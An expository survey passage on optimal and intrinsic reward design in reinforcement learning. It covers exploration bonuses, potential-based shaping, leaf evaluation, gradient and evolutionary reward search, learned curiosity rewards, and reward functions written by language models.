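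Ma and Lee's agent still plans with a frozen belief, so its reward, like the others, doesn't account for the last pull. But its guarantee is much better. The main term in their bound on the number of bad steps grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, while Strehl and Littman's bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁶. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 10⁶ and 10¹². For small ε, no algorithm could guarantee fewer bad steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

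### When uncertainty comes back

All these bonuses fade as the agent gathers experience, which is right if the world stays the same. If the world changes, as Sutton's mazes did, the bonus should grow again. *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* (Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) derives bonuses for this case from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and compares them with Sutton's Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

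A simple calculation shows what such a bonus might look like. Suppose a gate has a 1 per cent chance at every step of switching between open and shut, and the agent last saw it open n steps ago. The probability that it is open now is ½ + ½ × 0.98ⁿ, which gives these standard deviations:

| Steps since the agent last looked | Probability that the gate is open | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
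| 4 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

At first the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to √n, like the bonus Sutton chose for his changing mazes. Later it levels off at 0.5, because an agent is most uncertain about a gate when it thinks the gate is equally likely to be open or closed. The inverse-recency bonus also levels off, at 1.

The bird that can't see its worm would still lose such a bonus over time, because its model can't represent beliefs about where the next worm is. A bonus derived from an agent's beliefs can make up for not planning to learn about something only if the agent can have beliefs about it.

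## Changing the goal compared with improving the agent

A designer can help a struggling agent without giving it a goal she doesn't share. She could start it off with better value estimates, train its planner to estimate the value of the positions where its look-ahead stops, or let it plan for longer. If one of these brings the same gain with the same resources, she has little reason to reward the agent for something she doesn't value, such as wandering.

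### Added rewards that cancel out

Extra rewards can stop an agent from doing what its designer wants. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. Sorg recounts that the program rode in circles and never reached the goal unless they also punished it for travelling in the wrong direction.

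Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and there is no discounting, riding a metre closer adds 1 to the reward and riding a metre away subtracts 1. Riding in a full circle therefore adds nothing.

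With discounting, the same cancellation happens along any path. Over three steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and whichever was best remains best. This is called *potential-based shaping*. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant, can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment.

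Shaping looks like a change of goal, but for many learners it is only a change of starting point. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning. A Q-learner with shaping corrects its estimate Q(s, a) in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a).

Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state turns this into

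r + γ max [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

An ordinary Q-learner whose estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state has the same error. So if one learner receives shaping, and another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates, both make the same corrections from the same experiences. They also act alike, because adding the same amount to every action's estimate in a state doesn't change which action has the highest estimate.

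The constant penalties in Fish-or-Bait and Boxes are the simplest case. If Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, F equals c at every step. The researchers had already tested part of the objection, because they tuned that constant for the designer's reward in both experiments and the best reward still beat the best uniform starting value. They didn't try starting values that vary from place to place, such as a potential equal to the true value function. But a designer who knows that function has already solved the problem, and Sorg remarks that finding the best shaping reward amounts to finding that function.

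Wiewiora advises setting the starting values directly, instead of shaping, whenever the agent keeps its estimates in a table. He also warns that if the potential starts the estimates too low, the time the agent needs to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### A guarantee about a policy the agent never follows

Shaping preserves the optimal policy, but this guarantee helps only if the agent eventually finds that policy, which a bounded agent may never do.

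The bird that can't see its worm has unlimited look-ahead, so any potential based on what it observes cancels out of its plans and leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every plan. The potential cancels along imagined paths as well as real ones, so this holds even if the bird's model is wrong. The bird ranks its options as it did before and goes back to the corridor where it last ate. No shaping reward of this kind can get it out, but the inverse-recency bonus did. The same argument applies to the bird that gets stuck in the dark room.

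Shaping can help a learner with a short life, because starting values affect what it tries first. This benefit comes from the learner's early behaviour, but shaping's guarantee concerns its eventual behaviour. In Fish-or-Bait, shaping preserves the policy of fishing, which an agent with a life of 20,000 steps should avoid.

### Scoring the position where the search stops

Shaping does more for a planner with a short look-ahead. If the planner stops after d steps, the added rewards along each path come to

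γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀).

The second term is the same for every plan that starts from the current state, so the planner can ignore it. This leaves a score for the state where the plan ends, discounted by d steps.

Game programmers know this as *leaf evaluation*. A planner's possible futures branch like a tree, and the positions where it stops looking are the leaves. Claude Shannon described the idea for chess in 1950, proposing that a program that can't search to the end of the game estimate how promising each leaf looks. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) proved that a shaping reward with potential Φ and a leaf score of Φ lead a depth-limited planner to the same choices.

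If the leaf score is the true value function and the model is correct, even one step of look-ahead is enough to choose the best action, because the planner calculates everything before the leaf exactly and the score accounts for everything beyond it. Sorg and his co-authors conclude that no reward can beat the best leaf score for a planner whose only limitation is that it stops too soon.

The first corridor experiment fits that description, since the bird could see the worm and the cut-off was its main problem. The objection therefore holds there, because a good leaf score would have done at least as well as the novelty bonus without rewarding the bird for anything the designer doesn't value. However, the leaf score would have had to contain the distances in that grid, while the bonus required only a record of what the bird had done recently.

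### Two routes to the same square

Every leaf score matches some reward, so the best reward from an unrestricted set does at least as well as the best leaf score. Like the original guarantee, this leaves open whether rewards ever do strictly better.

Designed rewards can improve on a leaf score only by distinguishing between paths. Suppose two routes lead to the same square in the same number of steps, one through a dark room and one around it, and neither passes a worm. A leaf score gives both routes the same total because they end in the same state, whereas a reward can give the first route a lower total by penalizing entry to the room.

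That distinction doesn't matter for a planner that calculates every path correctly, but most planners for large worlds approximate. Sorg and colleagues examined two of them. *Sparse Sampling* draws a few of an action's possible outcomes from the model and averages over those, instead of considering them all. *UCT*, which programmers had used to play Go, simulates a limited number of complete paths and concentrates on the moves that have done well so far. It values a move by the average result of all the paths that began with it, including early ones in which it followed a good move with a bad one. These errors arise throughout the tree, where a score at the leaf can't easily correct them.

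Sorg tested this in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Each trial used a different random maze. Reaching the goal earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Falling into a pit earns nothing and also returns it to the start. Each move has a one-in-five chance of going sideways, with either side equally likely.

An agent that walks past a pit on one side has a 10 per cent chance of falling in. A planner that samples two outcomes for each action, as Sorg's did, will get no falls 81 per cent of the time. Otherwise it will usually get one fall and one safe outcome, and overestimate the danger fivefold. A reward could include a fixed penalty for walking beside pits, which doesn't depend on the outcomes sampled.

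Sorg compared learned rewards, which could assign a value to every combination of state, action and next state, with learned leaf scores, which had one value per state. A gradient algorithm adjusted both while the agent acted. He also tried leaf scores from a separate value-learning method and from the true value function. With Sparse Sampling, averaged over 100 trials, the learned rewards beat the learned leaf scores at every depth he tested, from one step to four, and brought the agent close to optimal behaviour. With the true values at the leaves, the agent did better looking one step ahead than three, because sampling errors built up over the longer look-ahead.

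For UCT he removed the sideways slips, leaving only the errors from poorly chosen simulations. The agent simulated 100 paths per decision and looked up to 15 steps ahead. Learned rewards again came close to optimal behaviour at every depth, while leaf scores helped less as the look-ahead grew. At a depth of five, a learned leaf score also beat the true value function, so even correct values aren't always the best ones to give a planner that makes mistakes.

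Marble Maze is a favourable test for changing the reward in one respect, because a table with an entry for every state, action and next state can specify what to do in every state. At a depth of one, the agent picks the action with the best reward in the table, so the table is effectively a policy. The agent's near-optimal behaviour may come more from learning the solution to a small maze than from finding a goal that suits a poor planner.

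### Othello

Othello is a fairer test because nobody could store a separate reward for each of its roughly 10²⁸ positions. Sorg's designer gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The leaf scores and the general rewards both used 64 weights, one per square, which are added for the agent's pieces and subtracted for its opponent's.

A leaf score applies the weights to the pieces once, at the end of each simulated line of play, whereas the reward applies them after every move. If the agent takes a corner on the third move of a 16-move line and keeps it, the corner counts 14 times towards the reward and once towards the leaf score.

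The agent used UCT with 100 simulated lines per move. Its opponent used the same planner, the same look-ahead and the designer's reward. Over 50,000 games, the results depended on how far the players looked ahead:

| Look-ahead of both players | General reward compared with leaf scores |
|---|---|
| 2 moves | No better |
| 16 moves | Better than every leaf score tried |
| 32 moves | No significant difference between the best of each |

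At two moves, there are few errors inside the tree to correct. Sorg suspects that at 32 moves, 100 simulated lines of that length are too few for either method to correct the estimates. He expected the advantage to return with more simulations but didn't test this.

He also played agents with different look-aheads against the same two-move opponent. The 16-move agent with the learned reward averaged about 0.94 points a game, and the best two-move agent, which used a leaf score, averaged 0.88. Those figures don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the first agent also simulated eight times as many moves per decision.

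The objection therefore holds for exact planners but fails for at least some inexact ones. The Othello result is modest, though, because it depends on a moderate look-ahead and a very simple description of the board. A richer set of features would have improved the leaf scores too.

### Giving both sides the same computing time

A designer could also reply that she would rather spend the effort on planning. Bratman and colleagues address this with their strong mitigation test, which limits the computing time per decision to τ and compares two designers. The first spends all of that time planning with her own reward. The second splits it between planning and searching for a better reward. Both choose the settings that work best within the limit. Strong mitigation means that the second designer gets more of what she wants.

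The second designer has to accept a weaker planner to pass. Her agent has an inner part that plans with whatever reward it currently has, and an outer part that sees the designer's reward and keeps changing the inner part's reward to increase the designer's. The outer part has its own bandit problem, in which the arms are candidate rewards. It has to keep each candidate for a while before judging it, because a single step gives little evidence of the candidate's longer-term effects.

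The first test used a small grid with three corridors. Each corridor had a permanent supply of food worth 0.01, and one also had a meal worth 1, which moved to a different corridor after the agent ate it. The planners looked 3 to 11 steps ahead. The outer part could add three terms to the designer's reward: a bonus for places the agent hadn't visited lately, a bonus for rarely tried actions, and a term for the distance to the meal. One version chose among 125 combinations of weights, and another adjusted the weights with the gradient algorithm.

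With a look-ahead of five, every agent that learned its reward beat the ordinary planner with the same look-ahead. The extra learning took extra time, so this result alone doesn't show strong mitigation. When Bratman and colleagues compared agents by time, learning a reward worked better below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. Above that, the ordinary planner did better, and with a look-ahead of 11 it behaved optimally.

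Further experiments repeated the comparison with UCT in larger corridors with pits, and again with dark rooms that the planner's model couldn't represent. In a fourth world, the agent drove a taxi and had to pick up a passenger and take them to one of four places.

| World | When learning a reward was the better use of time |
|---|---|
| Small corridors | Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision |
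| Larger corridors, correct model given | Below about 8 milliseconds |
| Larger corridors, model learned | At every setting tested |
| Dark rooms, faulty model given | Below about 2 milliseconds |
| Dark rooms, faulty model learned | At every setting tested |
| Taxi, correct model given | Below about 4 milliseconds |

In the rows with a learned model, the novelty rewards helped partly by speeding up the learning of that model.

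In the taxi world, no single reward helped much. The outer part did well only when it learned which reward to choose in each situation, effectively giving the taxi a series of small goals. This arrangement did badly when the planner also had to learn its model, perhaps because the inner part kept changing while the outer part was learning about it.

Bratman and colleagues also played Othello, on six-by-six and eight-by-eight boards, with 12 runs of 30,000 games for each agent. The planners looked 5 to 25 moves ahead and simulated 50 to 500 lines of play. Learning a reward nearly doubled the time per move with the longest look-ahead and the most simulations, but agents that learned a reward still did better than ordinary planners that took as long.

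These tests address the objection that a designer could plan for longer instead of changing the reward, but not the objection that a designer could use leaf scores. The ordinary planners received only the designer's reward, while their rivals could use the distance to the food or the value of each square on the board. Either could have served as a leaf score. Bratman and colleagues say that a learned reward may help UCT partly by providing a better evaluation at the end of its simulated lines. Sorg did compare rewards with leaf scores, but at fixed settings, although leaf scores tend to work better with a shorter look-ahead. The decisive experiment would give both methods the same information and the same time, and tune the settings separately for each.

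### When improving the agent is the better investment

In the small corridors, a fraction of a millisecond more per decision made the search for a reward pointless, and a faster computer would lower that threshold. If the designer can give the agent enough computing time to plan properly, she should do that first. A leaf score suits an exact planner that has a good model but stops too soon, and better starting values suit a learner that keeps a table. A faulty model is worth repairing if the repair is practical. The bird that tracked which corridors it had checked ate about 50% more than the bird with the best novelty bonus.

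A separate search for a reward can take far more computing than it saves. The search in Boxes took 10.8 million simulated lifetimes, even before counting the different learning rates. No designer would do that for one agent with one life. Bratman and colleagues point out that such a search can still be worthwhile if the designer uses the resulting reward for long enough. If a search takes as much computing as a million decisions with the old reward, and the new reward halves the computing per decision, the savings equal the computing used in the search after two million decisions.

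The reward also takes computing time and memory. Sorg notes that a designer could in principle move all of an agent's computation into its reward, so a comparison that leaves out the reward's computation can make any agent seem to need very little. The comparison should also count the memory used for the inverse-recency bonus.

His best argument for working on rewards is that they may carry over to new worlds better than a table of values or a fixed policy. A reward affects behaviour through the agent's model, so when the map changes and the agent learns the new one, its plans change too. His evidence is the penalty for model error that worked in both Dark Room and Windy, though those two worlds are very alike. The drawback is that the agent has to plan or learn before a reward can affect what it does, whereas a ready-made policy works at once.

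## How good reward functions are found

The searches behind Fish-or-Bait and Boxes tested every candidate reward on a grid of values, which works only when the reward has very few adjustable numbers. Fish-or-Bait had three, which gave nearly 60,000 candidates. A fourth would have raised the count to 2.3 million, and ten to about 8 × 10¹⁵. A neural network that computes a reward from a picture has thousands of adjustable numbers. Each candidate also takes many simulated lifetimes to test.

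Exhaustive search makes it obvious which rewards are being considered. With the faster methods that replaced it, it can be harder to tell whether curiosity emerged from the search or the researchers supplied it. If a search selects a novelty reward from a list of candidates, that is evidence that novelty rewards are useful. When the search builds the reward from something simpler, the result is also evidence about how such rewards could arise.

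### Climbing a gradient within one life

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis called their own earlier searches inefficient and proposed *policy gradient for reward design* (PGRD), an algorithm that improves the reward during the agent's single lifetime. PGRD later adjusted the rewards in Marble Maze.

An ordinary policy gradient method nudges the numbers that define a policy in whatever direction brings more reward. Sorg and colleagues noticed that a planner turns a reward into behaviour, so the reward's weights are also settings of the policy, and the same method can adjust them. Let the agent's reward be a weighted sum of features, η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂ + …, where one feature might be eating a worm and another the time since the bird's last visit to a square. At each step:

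1. The bird plans with its current reward, which gives a value Q(a) for each action.
2. It picks an action at random, with probabilities μ(a) = e^(τQ(a)) / Σ e^(τQ(b)).
3. The designer's reward r arrives, and the algorithm updates a running record z and then the weights:

z ← βz + ∇μ(a)/μ(a)

η ← η + α(rz − λη)

In the corridor experiments τ was 100, so an action whose planned value was 0.01 higher than another's was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The randomness matters because if the bird always took its top-rated action, a small change in the weights would usually leave its behavior the same, giving the algorithm no information about which way to adjust them.

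The symbol ∇ stands for a list of derivatives, one for each weight. Each measures how much likelier the chosen action would become if that weight rose slightly. The record z is a running sum of these derivatives, in which older ones fade. With β at 0.9, the derivatives for an action three steps before a meal still count at 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of their original size. The step size is α, and λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero.

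Suppose the bonus for neglected squares leads the bird to choose the bottom corridor, and it finds a worm there a few steps later. A larger novelty weight would have made that choice more likely, so the entry for novelty in z is positive, and eating the worm raises the weight. The weight updates use the designer's reward, even though the bird plans with its own.

The difficult part is the derivative, because the weights affect the action only through the planning. Sorg and colleagues adapted a result by Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári:

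∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, a*)

Here a* is the best action in s′. The formula has the same form as the planning calculation, so the agent can do both in one pass. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇R is the list of those features. The derivative of a plan's value with respect to the novelty weight is therefore the discounted amount of novelty the agent expects to collect by following the plan.

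Sorg and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the weights converge to stable points of this process, which typically lie at a local peak in the designer's return. The proof assumes a fixed model, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a world in which the starting position doesn't affect the long-run average. This guarantee is weaker than the one for exhaustive search, because there may be a higher peak elsewhere and the theorem doesn't establish that the final reward is at least as good as the designer's own. The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions, since the researchers kept α constant, set λ to 0 and in some cases let the bird learn its model as it went.

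In the main test, birds that could see the worm lived for 5,000 steps in the version of the corridors where moves sometimes go astray. Every bird started with the designer's reward. Birds that could look seven steps ahead didn't need a different one. At every shorter look-ahead, birds whose reward adapted ended up eating more often, on average over 130 runs, than birds whose reward stayed fixed. With the time-since-visit features, birds that looked four to six steps ahead reached the best possible rate.

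In a second test, the birds had a reward table with an entry for every observation and action, and a false model that left out the walls between the corridors. All of them eventually reached the best possible rate, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Birds that looked further ahead learned even more slowly. The fastest was the one that used only its immediate reward and so ignored the model.

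One life of 5,000 steps is far less than the millions of lives that Boxes required. Sorg and colleagues still did some outer search, though, trying a range of step sizes and six values of β for every look-ahead and reporting the best.

The designers supplied the basis for curiosity by including time-since-visit features in the reward from the start. The weights on these features began at zero, and PGRD learned nonzero values for them. The table of observations and actions could not have produced a reward for novelty because it contained no record of the past.

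### Breeding rewards

PGRD requires a differentiable planner, but evolutionary methods need only the agent's score over each lifetime, so they can find rewards for any kind of agent. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) evolved rewards in the form of small computer programs. Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, tests each one, discards the poor performers and makes new programs by altering and recombining the good ones.

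*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), a short companion paper, reported early results from the world with food in one corner and water in another. The evolved reward programs could take the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, as the rewards in Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search. They still did better than the best reward from that search, because evolution could find values between the points of the search's grid.

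Niekum then added the agent's two coordinates as inputs. The larger search lagged behind the smaller one until about the tenth generation and then overtook it, though the final reward was only slightly better. Adding two or four meaningless inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, slowed progress very little. They would slow an exhaustive search much more, since each irrelevant input multiplies the number of candidates. However, the world was tiny, and none of the inputs recorded where the agent had been, so evolution could not produce a reward for curiosity.

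Eight years later, Jaderberg and colleagues evolved rewards for a far harder task in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Their agents played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, with only the screen's pixels and the game points as input. The designers wanted wins, but a win comes at the end of a long match and gives little guidance about any single action. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for events along the way, such as capturing a flag. In a large tournament, the trained agents won more often than strong human players.

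*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the two searches. Each agent learns to maximise its internal reward, while an outer process called *population-based training* replaces weak agents with altered versions of better ones, changing their internal rewards and settings such as the learning rate. The outer process runs while the agents are still learning, so it can discard a bad reward before an agent's lifetime ends.

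This speed makes the result harder to interpret. When an agent inherits a successful rival's skills along with its reward, the reward may spread because the rival was already good. The optimal reward problem instead tests each candidate reward on a fresh agent. The researchers also chose what the internal rewards could include. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) notes that these rewards were built from game points, so evolution could change how much an agent valued a flag but could not make it like unfamiliar parts of the map.

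### Learning a reward and a policy together

Neural networks made it possible to do without hand-picked features. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) extended PGRD to Atari games, using a network to compute a reward bonus from images of the screen. The agent planned with UCT, the method of simulated lines of play described in the previous section, and used the game emulator as its model. This model was exact, so the bonus had to make up for limited search rather than errors in the model.

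An agent that learns its policy without a planner needs a different derivative. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) found one in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* by differentiating through the learning step. Their agent has a policy network with weights θ and a reward network with weights η. The reward network produces an extra reward, which the agent multiplies by a constant λ and adds to the designer's reward.

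The inner step improves the policy by the agent's combined reward:

θ′ = θ + α G(s, a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

G(s, a) is the discounted total of both rewards from that moment on, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives the chosen action. If the total is high, the step makes the action more likely.

The outer step improves the reward network by the designer's return alone, written J:

η′ = η + β ∇_η J(θ′), where ∇_η J(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J(θ′) × ∇_η θ′

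The extra reward affects J only by changing the policy, so the chain rule splits the derivative in two. One part is how the designer's return would change if the new policy changed. The other is how the new policy would have changed if the extra reward had been different, and it follows from the inner step:

∇_η θ′ = αλ [Σ γᵏ ∇_η r_η(s_k, a_k)] ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

where r_η is the extra reward and k counts the steps from the action onwards.

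A one-step choice shows how this works. Suppose an agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise left, and the designer's reward is 1 for right and 0 for left. The extra reward for going right is η. Both θ and η start at 0, and α, β and λ are all 1. On average, the inner step raises θ to 0.25, which makes the chance of going right 56 per cent. This new θ increases with η at a rate of 0.25, and the designer's return increases with θ at a rate of about 0.246. The product is about 0.06, so the outer step raises η from 0 to 0.06. In a task this simple, a larger learning rate would have the same effect as the extra reward, but in longer tasks the extra reward can also go to an early action whose benefit comes later.

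Zheng and colleagues used the same episode for both steps to reduce the experience needed, and corrected for the old policy having generated that episode.

The researchers tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. Agents with the learned reward beat ordinary agents on all 15 games, by more than ten per cent on nine of them. They also beat agents that got a constant bonus for staying alive on 13 games. These comparisons somewhat favour the method, because the researchers tried several weights for the learned reward and plotted the best results, but left the ordinary agents at their default settings and tuned the bonus for staying alive on only two games.

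A second set of tests used five simulated bodies that had to learn to move. To make learning harder, the researchers accumulated the designer's reward and delivered it every 20 steps. This time they did not tune the method for each body. The learned reward helped with four of the bodies and hurt with the fifth, a four-legged "ant". They then trained the policy on the learned reward alone, using the designer's reward only to train the reward network. The policy did about as well as with both rewards on three bodies, worse on one and better on one. The reward network had evidently learned much of the task, and it could provide a reward at every step instead of every twentieth.

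The method is badly suited to producing curiosity, for two reasons. First, the learned reward depends only on the current observation and action, so it can't reflect how often the agent has visited a place. Second, the outer step evaluates the reward by its effect on the very next policy, but exploration usually hurts performance at first and improves it only after many more steps of learning.

### Rewards learned across lifetimes

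Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, removed both obstacles. They gave the reward network a memory of the agent's life so far and judged the network by the designer's return over that whole life. Each life began with a new, randomly initialised agent and a new task, so only the learned reward carried over from one life to the next. Within each life, the agent pursued only this learned reward.

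A life can include thousands of policy updates, and differentiating through all of them would take too much computation. Zheng and colleagues differentiated through five at a time and trained another network to estimate the return from the rest of the life. The search still took a lot of computation, because they updated the reward network 200,000 times and averaged each update over 64 lives running in parallel.

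In the Empty Rooms world, an invisible goal lies somewhere in four rooms. It stays in the same place for a life of 200 episodes and then moves. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning to it. Agents with this reward learned faster than agents with the designer's reward or with a bonus based on visit counts. This is partly because the reward network could learn from earlier lives that there is exactly one goal. The count bonus, which didn't use this information, kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

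The researchers gave the reward network a memory, judged the reward over a long enough period, and used a family of worlds in which unvisited places might hold a prize. Under these conditions the agent became curious, even though the network had been given no count of visits or term for novelty. The agent's curiosity was terminal, since the reward for a new place was part of what it was built to pursue. But the network turned that reward on and off according to whether exploring could still help, much as a Bayes-optimal agent would start and stop exploring.

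The Random ABC world tests curiosity about what things are worth. A room contains three objects whose rewards stay fixed for a life of 50 episodes. At the start of each life, A's reward is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object. An agent that always goes to C can expect 0.25 per episode, or 12.5 over its life. If it tries A once and C once and then keeps to the better one, it can expect about 0.40 in each of the other 48 episodes, for a total of roughly 19. The learned reward produced nearly this strategy by encouraging agents to visit A and C early on and penalising visits to B throughout.

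The researchers removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. When the reward network received only the current step as input, performance fell in every world. When they judged the reward by single episodes instead of whole lives, performance fell in Random ABC and two related worlds. An episode that ends at a bad A looks like a failure by itself, but the agent can learn from it to choose C for the rest of its life.

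In one of those worlds, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise agents for going to the object that was still better. This made their choices less fixed, and they adapted faster when the swap came. The reward depended on the regular timing of the swaps, which no researcher had written into it, and not on novelty.

The experiments also tested Sorg's argument that rewards carry over to new conditions better than ready-made policies do. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with RL², which trains a policy with a memory across many lives. RL² did better at first because its agents already knew how to move around, but the agents with the learned reward caught up later. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, RL² did badly, while new agents could still learn from the same reward. The reward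 also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves and for Q-learners, although the researchers had trained it with a different learning method. It carried over to these agents because it was based on where the agent went, regardless of which action took it there.

All of these worlds were small grids, and the agents could carry information from one episode to the next only through slow changes in their policies. As with the bird that couldn't see its worm, much of the benefit came from putting a memory inside the reward.

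### Searching for curiosity programs

A trained reward network is hard to interpret, and one designed for pictures can't take joint angles as input. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched instead for short programs built from parts such as neural networks, memory buffers and distance measures. The parts adapt to each task's inputs and actions, so the same program can run in a maze or on a robot.

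Limiting programs to seven parts left about 52,000 valid candidates. Alet and colleagues saved computation by stopping runs that fell well behind the leaders and by predicting each program's score from its parts. The predictions correlated only moderately with actual scores (0.54), but they let the search concentrate on promising programs and test just 26,000. The whole search took 13 days of processor time, spread over 32 graphics processors.

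The winner, called FAST, was simpler than the limit allowed. It trains a network to predict, from the state the agent has just reached, which action the agent took. The network gradually learns to imitate the agent's habits. FAST then compares the network's predictions for the old state and the new one, and gives a large reward if they differ. In effect, the agent is rewarded more for moving between states in which it tends to act differently. Thirteen of the best 16 programs were variants of this idea, which the researchers had not seen before.

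In this phase the agent had no task, and the researchers scored each program by the number of different squares the agent visited in its life. They had assumed that exploring was good, and the search found ways of doing it, so the results don't show that curiosity emerged from a search for reward.

The next phase is more informative. Using a lunar landing game with its own score, Alet and colleagues searched 2,500 formulas for combining the curiosity reward i with the designer's reward r. The best was

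[(1 + i − t/T) i + (t/T) r] / (1 + i)

where t is the agent's age and T the length of its life. At birth this equals i, so the agent pursues nothing but curiosity. At the end it equals (i² + r)/(1 + i), which is almost the same as r when i is small. The bonuses in the section on planning over beliefs had the fault that they didn't shrink as the agent ran out of time to use what it learned. Here a search that cared only about the game's score found a bonus that does. The researchers had made the agent's age available to the formula, but they hadn't told it to lose interest in novelty.

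With this formula fixed, they tried the 16 best programs on two simulated bodies, and compared them with three curiosity rewards that other researchers had designed by hand. The weak baselines gave the agent a constant or random bonus. These are the ranges, one standard deviation either side, for the average reward per episode:

| Source of the bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
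| Program search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Designed by hand | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs found by the search matched the hand-made ones. This is a respectable result, because the search chose them in a small grid world and they were then tested on walking and hopping. However, each program was run only twice on each body.

### Changing the learning rule instead

A reward affects a learner only through the learner's updates, so an outer search could also change those updates directly. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues asked whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as the value function. A later version by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) works on a much larger scale. It is described in *disco rl*, the project page for an article in *Nature*.

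In the 2025 system, a neural network called the meta-network takes in an agent's rewards and predictions and determines how the agent should change. Some of those predictions have no assigned meaning, and the search can find a use for them. Hundreds of agents with the same meta-network learn in parallel in different environments. The outer search then differentiates through the agents' learning, much as Zheng and colleagues did for rewards, and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made the agents perform better.

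Oh and colleagues trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, and it worked in other sets of games without further adjustment. They then trained a second rule, Disco103, on a larger collection of environments. They report that the rules outperform or compete with the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks, and that results improve as the training environments become more varied.

In the earlier table of six agents, this search moves from A towards B, because the designer keeps her own reward and improves the agent's other settings. The published summary doesn't indicate that the rule makes agents seek novelty. The discovered predictions concern things such as large upcoming rewards and how varied the agent's next choices will be. If the rule did encourage exploration, it would be hard to call that terminal or instrumental curiosity, because the agent has no separate reward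 to check for a novelty term.

It's unclear which kind of outer search finds the best reward functions for a given amount of computing time. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between the methods.

### Rewards written by language models

The newest searches keep the outer loop but change where the candidate rewards come from. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent with each one and evaluates the results by the designer's score. The language model then receives the best program and a summary of how training went, and writes improved versions. Each run had five rounds of 16 programs. The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83 per cent of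 29 simulated tasks.

Eighty candidates is far fewer than the 54,000 in Boxes. Genetic programming starts with random programs, most of them useless, while a language model's first candidates resemble an experienced engineer's first guess. Each candidate still requires a full training run, so the saving comes entirely from testing fewer candidates.

The work on Gran Turismo had no designer's score to guide the search, so another model judged the resulting driving against written instructions. Such a search can only find rewards that suit the judge. If the judge misses a fault in the driving, that fault will not count against the reward that produced it.

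The rewards that a language model writes in *Eureka* are mostly built from quantities the simulator already tracks, such as speeds and distances, and these describe progress on the task. A language model could also easily write an exploration bonus, but it has probably read about such bonuses. If it chose one, that would be some evidence that the bonus suits the task, but hardly any evidence that curiosity can emerge where nobody has thought of it.

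## What happens to novelty rewards as agents become more capable

A reward that makes up for a limitation should matter less once the limitation is gone. An unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward its designer doesn't share, and the novelty bonus didn't help a bird that could see the worm and plan eight steps ahead. But it also didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, and most real improvements start and end somewhere between these extremes. Researchers have added novelty bonuses to far larger systems, first for video games and then for language models, and their results give some idea of whether the benefit shrinks as agents improve.

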